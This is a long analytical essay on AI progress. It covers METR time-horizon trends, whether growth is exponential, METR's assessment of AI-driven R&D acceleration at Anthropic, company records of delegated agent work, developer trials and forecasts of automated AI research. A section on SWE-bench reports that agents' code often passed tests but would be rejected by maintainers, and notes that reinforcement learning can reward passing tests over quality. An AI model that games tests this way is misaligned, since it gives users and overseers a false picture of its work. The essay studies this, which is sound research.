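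Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about products of evenly staggered S-curves. If three technologies each double every month until they level off one after another, their product at first grows eightfold a month. Growth drops to fourfold when the first technology levels off, then to twofold after the second, and it stops after the third. The product therefore keeps growing rapidly long after the first technology has stalled. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving soon enough to sustain it.

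The theorem alone, however, doesn't explain why METR's trend has bent upwards on a logarithmic axis since 2024. Multiplying S-curves adds their growth rates, and each of those rates only falls, so the product bends downwards on that axis. The fitted model can reproduce an upward bend only because reasoning switches on partway through. That is a fair description of what happened, but it means the explanation depends mostly on the timing of breakthroughs, and the theorem can't predict when the next one will come.

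Recent evidence also casts doubt on this model. It puts reasoning ability at half its ceiling on 6 June 2026, its inflection point, so further growth in reasoning can at most double the horizon after that date, and base ability should have had little growth left by then. At METR's latest rate, the horizon would have completed that doubling by late September. Ge and colleagues' forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so results have only recently been able to distinguish the two. But Claude Fable 5.2 was above the ECI's earlier trend in November, and nothing in the public record looks like a plateau yet.

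### How little the data can settle

A reanalysis of METR's individual task results, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the logarithm of the horizon: a straight line (ordinary exponential growth), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033, while the quadratic, which is faster than exponential, reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032.

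METR's original paper found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Epoch AI later compared eight curves, including more extreme candidates such as a hyperbola and an exponential fitted to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The latter would mean that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. None of the eight curves levelled off at a ceiling, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a plateau is coming.

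### Why growth might be faster than exponential

A researcher who can run a two-month project can usually run a four-month one, since both need similar planning, note-taking and checking. If AI acquires these general skills, later doublings of its time horizon should be easier than earlier ones. METR's researcher accepts a strong form of this argument, which holds that growth must eventually become faster than exponential because artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity.

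People also fail more often at METR's longer tasks, so the premise isn't literally true of them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures AI against human reliability, by finding the longest tasks at which a model succeeds at least as often as people do. Suppose people complete two-hour tasks half the time and the model completes four-hour tasks half the time, but the model's success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. With slopes (β in METR's formula) of 0.4 for people and 0.6 for the model, the two are equally reliable at 16 hours. If the model's slope improves to 0.5, that point moves to 64 hours, and at 0.45 it moves to 1,024 hours. At 0.4 the model is more reliable than people at every task length, so its human-relative horizon is infinite, although its ordinary horizon is still four hours.

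Horizons measured this way are stronger evidence of faster-than-exponential growth than METR's own figures, but they are very unstable because the formula divides by the difference between two uncertain slopes. A follow-up is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, or about 840,000 years. The method's author considers the trend in the slopes noisy and advises against extrapolating from it alone.

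The AI Futures Project built the idea of easier doublings into a forecasting model. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The model forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is compared with the one before. METR's researcher notes that changing this parameter can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what the parameter's value should be.

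The arithmetic shows why it matters so much. The table starts from a horizon of eight hours and assumes that the next doubling takes four months. (The group's model counts effective compute instead of months, but the effect is similar.)

| Each doubling compared with the last | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a 130-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes 10% longer | 46 | 127 | Never |
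| Takes the same time | 32 | 60 | Never |
| Takes 10% less time | 23 | 32 | 40 |
| Takes 20% less time | 17 | 19 | 20 |

Horizons in years are measured in working years of about 2,000 hours. After three doublings, the "same time" and "10% less" rows differ by only about five weeks (12 months against 10.8), so it would be hard to tell them apart with real data. They reach the 130-year horizon more than two years apart.

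The answer also depends on how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. These changes and new data moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called these "huge weaknesses" of the method and doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

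### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI that speeds up AI research could also make growth faster than exponential, even if later doublings are no easier than earlier ones. Better models would help researchers build still better ones, so the growth rate would keep rising. The best public evidence for this mechanism is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

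METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would not be surprising. From August to October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

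The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

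METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

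If the slope of an index like AECI doubles and then stays constant, growth is still exponential, with a shorter doubling time. Growth would be faster than exponential only if the slope kept increasing, and METR's estimate is based on one change of slope.

### Whether the acceleration will compound

Ajeya Cotra thinks it could compound very quickly. She works at METR but was not part of this project and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubled pace to how much AI must be helping researchers:

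1. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole speed-up. If methods used to contribute half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast. If they contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Since AI may not have caused all of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
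2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so output two to three times as high takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report for themselves. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to experiments in step 2. For example, if compute mattered twice as much as labour, output would grow with the cube root of labour, and the same step would give a speed-up of 8 to 27 times.

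Step 3 also works against compounding. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds labour, the speed-up will fade. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of progress on the index came with a very large increase in labour. He has raised his estimate of the second link only slightly. The result counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without faster growth in compute, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third link also looks a little stronger to him.

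Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he thought, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "could still go either way". The AI Futures Project is less cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate the acceleration due to AI at 1.7-fold. Their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching this level by November 2026 at less than 4%. This is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the group had earlier judged overall progress to be slower than the scenario. All of the forecasters now expect an AI that outperforms human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Much of this change doesn't depend on compounding, because extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line also gives a date before the end of 2027 in their model.

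### Doubts about the trend lines

The size of Anthropic's acceleration depends on where one puts the break between the earlier and later trend lines. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates from April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger advance than usual. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope of the internal index rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold, because the second line then runs straight from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

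That suggests a one-off jump. A larger model could raise scores once without changing how fast Anthropic improves its methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone allow this reading, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew that chart with a jump at Mythos and found that a 1.6- to 1.7-fold rise in slope then fits the data well. This would still be a substantial acceleration, but less of it would be attributable to AI. Dprkay also points to hiring, which two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

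In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic objection by comparing the ECI trends of individual companies. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it used to. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should be different. Anthropic may have just gotten the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

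An industry's growth can also accelerate even when no single company's growth does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up a growing share of the total.

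### A passing effect of reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning explains the fast pace, the pace may not last. While reinforcement learning uses only a small part of a company's training compute, the company can increase that part much faster than the total. Suppose total compute grows fivefold a year, while compute for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 25-fold a year. Its share would be 5% after one year and 25% after two, and would pass 100% during the third. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as the total. Dprkay suspects that its share is already too high to double again.

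On this account, METR's doubling time should drift back towards the older seven months, but the gains would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about 11 times as long as if they had doubled every seven. METR has not measured such a slowdown so far. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, also began to fall faster in early 2026, so reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the only cause of recent progress across the industry.

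METR's finding about compute doesn't settle the question for Anthropic, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures for each kind of training, but they aren't public. The next year of scores should be more informative. Anthropic's line should stay straight at the new slope or flatten if the company gained once from reinforcement learning, but keep getting steeper if AI-assisted research is compounding.

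## What happens when AI does real work

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and a known way to score the result, which much of the work people do in companies lacks. AI companies have recently begun to publish records of the tasks their employees hand over to agents. Success on these tasks is harder to judge but closer to what most people want to know about AI.

### OpenAI's record of delegated research

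In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in. That was up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives the figures for longer tasks.

| Estimated human time | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
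| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the task lengths are estimates. OpenAI explained its method in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier classifies each session by whether the agent did what the researcher asked. Task length is how long a person would have taken, which OpenAI estimated rather than timing people as METR did. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. These may well include a lot of open-ended work, so the success rates probably describe the more clear-cut part of what researchers delegate. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they can't be compared directly with those from September.

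The table also counts a task as a failure if the agent succeeded with a little help. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents finished at least 70% of these tasks with or without help, half of them alone. This estimate is rough because the method changed, but it shows that the success rate depends heavily on whether help is allowed.

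Changes in what researchers delegate could also raise the overall success rate, even if the agents haven't improved. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%. Researchers who learn what agents are good at would produce this kind of shift without intending to.

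The bias can also hide some of the improvement, because people hand agents vaguer and more difficult work as they come to trust them, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since one three-hour task can be much messier than another. OpenAI cautions that the figures do not isolate changes in capability.

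### What the record implies about growth

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough time horizons. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) and draw METR's curve through both points:

| | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope (β) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, equivalent to doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Success rose proportionally more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and widened the gap between the two horizons.

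The curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of the data. Still, the exercise suggests that the same record can support a claim of either fast exponential growth or near-stagnation, depending on the level of reliability required. The result also conflicts with METR's finding that the two horizons grow at similar rates on its own tasks.

### Naam's argument

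The writer Ramez Naam used the company records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compared the time horizons in these records, at 80% success, with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. METR has not measured every recent model, so he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style horizons. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

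Naam also estimates the horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The two figures are similar, and OpenAI's is close to the 16 minutes from the rough calculation above.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research and development from end to end. It finds that some components are being automated but that people remain involved. METR reached a more dramatic conclusion about Anthropic the following month, though Google was assessing itself, and Google and METR may have used different standards for "significant".

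Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored benchmarks mostly leave out. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure for the comparison. The conversion is rough. In one of METR's first two task suites, a doubling of the horizon corresponded to 5 points on the index, and in the other to 4. GPT-6 Astra scores 19 points above GPT-5, so its converted horizon changes by almost a factor of two depending on which figure is used.

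The 26.7-hour estimate looks especially doubtful. It is supposed to be a horizon at 80% success, but two months later Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of only up to 27 hours at 50% success. On METR's first suite, GPT-5's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the best public models have an 80% horizon of around 5 hours, about 25 times OpenAI's internal figure. This is far below Naam's most striking ratio, 133, but close to his ratio of 33 for matching models, so a very large gap remains.

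Another possible objection, that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, can't explain the 33-fold ratio, because the ratio compares OpenAI's record with the score of a matching model. Anthropic's lead on the index in early November was also only about 5 points, or roughly one doubling, while a 33-fold gap is about five doublings.

Anthropic publishes its own index, which measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), that share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The rise over six months is impressive, but a share of work can't be converted into a time horizon, and this one can double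 only once more, since a share above 50% can't double again.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work when it can't. People would fail at these tasks too, whereas at least one person has completed each of METR's timed tasks.

A few impossible tasks can make the measured 80% horizon much shorter. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks are impossible, the agents' October success rate on the remaining two-to-four-hour tasks is 54% instead of 46%, and the same calculation as before gives an 80% horizon of 34 minutes, twice the original estimate. If 30% are impossible, the horizon is about 78 minutes, nearly five times the original estimate. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share, but this seems the strongest of the three replies. The 80% horizon's sensitivity to impossible tasks also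 makes the 50% horizon a safer basis for comparison.

The two measures may also be based on different kinds of workers. METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders on tasks from METR's codebase. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's researchers would take, a 12-minute task might take an outsider an hour or two. That difference alone could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but it is unclear whose working time the classifier estimates.

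Impossible tasks or different units would widen the gap only if they changed over time. At 50% success, METR's recent trend would multiply the horizon by 3.9 in seven months, compared with 2.6 in OpenAI's record. So the gap seems to be growing, but by about half over that period, which is much less alarming than the comparison at 80%.

Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast of how long an agent can work unsupervised inside a company. His evidence against exponential growth is weaker. A doubling every five months would still be fast exponential growth, and seven months of data is too little to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

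### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids the problem of people choosing which tasks to delegate, because chance decides when they may use AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. They worked on large projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real problems that needed fixing, and METR randomly assigned each one to be fixed with or without AI tools.

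The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. This mistake matters at least as much as the slowdown, because many claims about AI and productivity, including the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, rely on people's impressions of their own work.

The result applies to one group of developers using the models of early 2025. The developers knew their code so well that they had little to gain from an assistant that didn't, and the models had time horizons of around an hour. By February 2026, METR had new data, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). More recent models seemed to speed developers up materially, but the raw estimates were modest. With AI, developers from the first trial took 18% less time and new recruits took 4% less, and both confidence intervals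 included zero.

METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because some developers had begun refusing to take part or withholding tasks that they expected AI to speed up, since they might have to do those tasks without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that benefit, the trial would measure a saving of only 14%.

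Developers also started running several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. For example, a developer who needs an hour to do each of three tasks by hand might run three agents in parallel and finish all three tasks in two hours. Each task then takes two hours instead of one, but the total time falls from three hours to two.

This way of working is now common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. METR has concluded that its trial method is no longer reliable, so the best experimental evidence about AI and productivity is among the most out of date. METR is looking at alternatives, such as analysing transcripts of agents' work.

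### Code that passes tests but not review

Automatic tests can also make agents' work look better than it is. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and a problem counts as solved if the model's code change passes the project's tests. In a study METR published in March 2026, four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

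Some of the rejected changes were poorly written, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't really fix the problem. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally get comments and try again. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current models may do better.

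If the rejected share stayed at one half, the benchmark would overstate how good the models are but not how fast they improve. METR found some signs that the maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the benchmark score, although it considered this evidence weaker. A slower rise would make sense, because reinforcement learning can reward code more easily for passing tests than for being worth keeping.

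### More code, somewhat more software

Studies of whole companies show large increases in the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise.

This is good evidence that the extra code wasn't simply broken, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done. Developers told to double a number may split their work into smaller pieces, and harmless changes aren't necessarily useful.

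Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked at finished software as well as coding. According to MIT Sloan's summary of their work (September 2026), AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. So the effect shrank at each step from writing code to releasing software to people using it.

Commenting on Anthropic's record of Claude's share of the work, Arvind Narayanan warns that delegating tasks is not the same as automating them, and that automating tasks does not automate a whole process or guarantee faster progress. He considers software development the natural precedent for what will happen in AI research. Many software teams already have AI write almost all their code. They ship software moderately faster, he writes, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the teams still need people.

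Narayanan also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could slow it further if researchers use similar models and end up with similar ideas. He presents this as a risk and thinks it is too early to know whether it will affect AI companies. The software precedent is firmer, but it comes from a period when agents mostly wrote code. It would be a poor guide if agents also learned to decide what is worth building.

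### Why effects lag behind ability

Suppose a software release takes ten hours, five on writing code and five on everything else, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the result. The table shows what happens if AI repeatedly doubles the speed of coding while the other work still takes five hours.

| Speed of coding | Hours per release | Releases per 40-hour week | Share of time spent on other work |
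| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1× | 10 | 4 | 50% |
| 2× | 7.5 | 5.3 | 67% |
| 4× | 6.3 | 6.4 | 80% |
| 8× | 5.6 | 7.1 | 89% |
| 16× | 5.3 | 7.5 | 94% |

Coding speed grows exponentially, but output levels off at eight releases a week. Each doubling helps less than the last because coding becomes a smaller share of the time each release takes. Someone who looked only at releases might conclude that AI had stopped improving.

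The same arithmetic fits the results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang. If releases rise by 30%, each one takes 23% less time. Coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%) cuts coding time by 64%. The two figures agree if coding makes up about 36% of the work on a release. This calculation applies their highest estimate to everyone, and more code isn't quite the same as faster coding, but a share of around a third is believable.

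The bottleneck can also move. If AI learned to do half of the other work, the limit in the table would rise from 8 releases a week to 16. Output would then grow quickly before levelling off again. Exponential growth in ability can therefore appear in the economy as a series of spurts, whose timing depends on which tasks AI learns next.

OpenAI's account of its own research follows this pattern. In September, it wrote that the least automatable tasks would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting, and several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall. One team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. But high-level planning still accounted for a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but this is hard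 to attribute to agents alone because the company also had far more computing power.

The division of labour is similar outside OpenAI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people decided most of what to do and Claude decided most of how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so expertise made the agent more useful.

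A survey at OpenAI suggests that agents can run for far more hours than their work is worth in human labor. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. The company asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. By that estimate, six people with agents are worth about as much as ten without, so each person's agents do the work of about two-thirds of a colleague.

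The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues. Even so, the answer is far from the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report. If agents multiplied everyone's labour by 12, a team could lose 90% of its people and still get more done. Part of the gap may come from waiting, since running agents aren't always producing anything useful. Researchers at OpenAI also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Of the ideas they discussed, they credited those behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents are starting to contribute ideas, one of the main bottlenecks may be easing.

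### Users and revenue

Demand for agents is growing faster than almost any measure of what they can do. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, which means it doubled at least every 2.6 months. Growth was fastest among people who aren't software developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users in this group has grown 137-fold since August 2025, though there were presumably very few of them to begin with, as Codex was designed for programmers.

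People are also asking agents to do longer tasks. In May 2026, more than 70% of users gave Codex at least one task that would take a person over an hour. The share of individual users who requested a task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. These figures count requests, so they don't show whether the agent completed the work. They do suggest that users found the agents worth trying on longer tasks, which is hard to explain if the agents improved only on benchmarks.

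Spending is a tougher test than use, because paying customers have some reason to think the product is worth the money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a company securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. That is a 12-fold increase, or a doubling every 3.3 months on average. But revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, so its doubling time lengthened from 2.3 months to 5.4.

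The slow quarter could be the start of an S-curve, and Amodei had predicted that growth would begin to slow in 2026. But one quarter doesn't establish a trend, and a doubling time of 5.4 months is still extraordinary for a company of this size. Revenue is also an ambiguous measure of AI's ability, since it can rise when customers leave a competitor and lag behind use when prices drop.

Inside OpenAI, use of agents has grown even faster than Anthropic's revenue. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's use came to a little over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. EconoTimes reports that researchers at the 90th percentile reached $23,000 a day. Part of the increase reflects a switch to more expensive models, and employees don't pay these prices themselves. An outside firm that spent $2,400 a day on agents for each researcher would spend more on them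 than most researchers earn, so growth at this rate could spread through the economy only if prices fell or the agents' work became much more valuable.

### The effect on GDP

The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. These effects are small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history, mainly because most of the money goes on imports. GDP includes only what a country produces, so when an American company buys $100 million of foreign chips, investment goes up by $100 million and net exports go down by the same amount.

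Furman's estimates also mostly describe the effects of building and financing AI, which would be much the same even if the finished data centres were useless. The work AI does should show up as higher productivity, meaning more output per hour worked. Furman calls the signs of this so far "debatable and not large".

Even large improvements in a few occupations have little effect on a whole economy. When AI makes a task cheaper, GDP rises by roughly the task's share of the economy's costs multiplied by the percentage saved. A 30% saving on work that accounts for 2% of all costs therefore raises GDP by 0.6%. Spread over three years, that is 0.2% a year, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in productivity. To raise GDP by 10%, AI would have to achieve the same 30% saving across a third of the economy, including many jobs that have no test suite to check the result.

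## How forecasts and expert surveys have fared

Several people published predictions of METR's time horizon for specific dates, early enough to score now. The best result to score them against is from November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks twice. The forecasters were looking at TH1 or TH1.1, but the November figures come from TH2, which is harder. METR has also revised individual measurements, correcting its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so it's hard to call any forecast between about 12 and 62 hours wrong.

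### Predictions of the time horizon

In a March 2025 paper, METR extended its long-run trend, in which horizons doubled about every seven months, and projected a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in about 2030. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors at METR still thought this projection had held up well, but it now looks too cautious. The best models had horizons of about an hour when the paper came out. Doubling every seven months would have brought them to about 7 hours by November 2026, a quarter of the 27 hours METR reported. Reaching one month from 27 hours takes another 2.6 doublings, which would happen by mid-2028 at the old pace or about September 2027 at the recent one.

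Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* in August 2025, when GPT-5 had just reached a time horizon of a little over two hours. He had thought that companies might reach 8 hours by then by greatly expanding reinforcement learning. Because they hadn't, he cut his probability that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He also predicted that the time horizon would double every 170 days for the next two years, a little slower than the 135 days he estimated for 2025 so far. Opus 4.6 reached 8 hours about six months later.

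Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and revised them within weeks on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but because growth might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6, which came out after her forecast, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite with estimated human times above eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if they could still be measured.

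Part of Cotra's reasoning was that very long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can usefully split a month of programming, but not an hour of debugging. If most year-long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might handle projects of almost any size by dividing the work among themselves. She doubts that this would fully work, since planning the division can itself take months.

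The table converts the forecasts into horizons for the same date. The calculations start from horizons of one hour in March 2025, 138 minutes for GPT-5, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1.1.

| Forecast | Made | Suite at the time | 50% horizon in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's long-run trend | March 2025 | TH1 | 7 hours |
| Greenblatt, 170-day doublings | August 2025 | TH1 | 16 hours |
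| Cotra, first median | January 2026 | TH1 | 24 hours (by 31 December) |
| Immediate return to 7-month doublings | Early 2026 | TH1.1 | 18 hours |
| No slowdown from 3.5-month doublings | Early 2026 | TH1.1 | 57 hours |
| Cotra, revised guess | Early 2026 | TH1.1 | Over 100 hours (by 31 December) |
| METR's result | November 2026 | TH2 | Up to 27 hours |

Greenblatt's forecast is more accurate if it starts from GPT-5's later TH1.1 value of 214 minutes, which gives 24 hours. He got the time horizon about right even though METR's latest doubling time is much shorter than his 170 days.

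Cotra's first forecast looks excellent and her revision far too high. Even if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the end of December, it will reach only about 35 hours, still within her original range. But her guesses were about the kind of tasks in METR's old suite, and the harder new tasks may have lowered the result. Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids that problem. In January, when the record was 155, she expected a top score of 169 at the end of 2026. With Claude Fable 5.2, the record had risen by 19 points, 5 more than she expected. If each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 4 or 5 points, the extra 5 points would raise her 24-hour forecast to about 50 hours. By this measure, her first forecast was too low and her revision still too high.

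*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the recent pace at one doubling every 3.5 months. Its best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. The horizon of 27 hours seems to support this forecast, since it is closer to the slow row of the table than to the fast one, but METR's doubling time of 3.6 months contradicts it.

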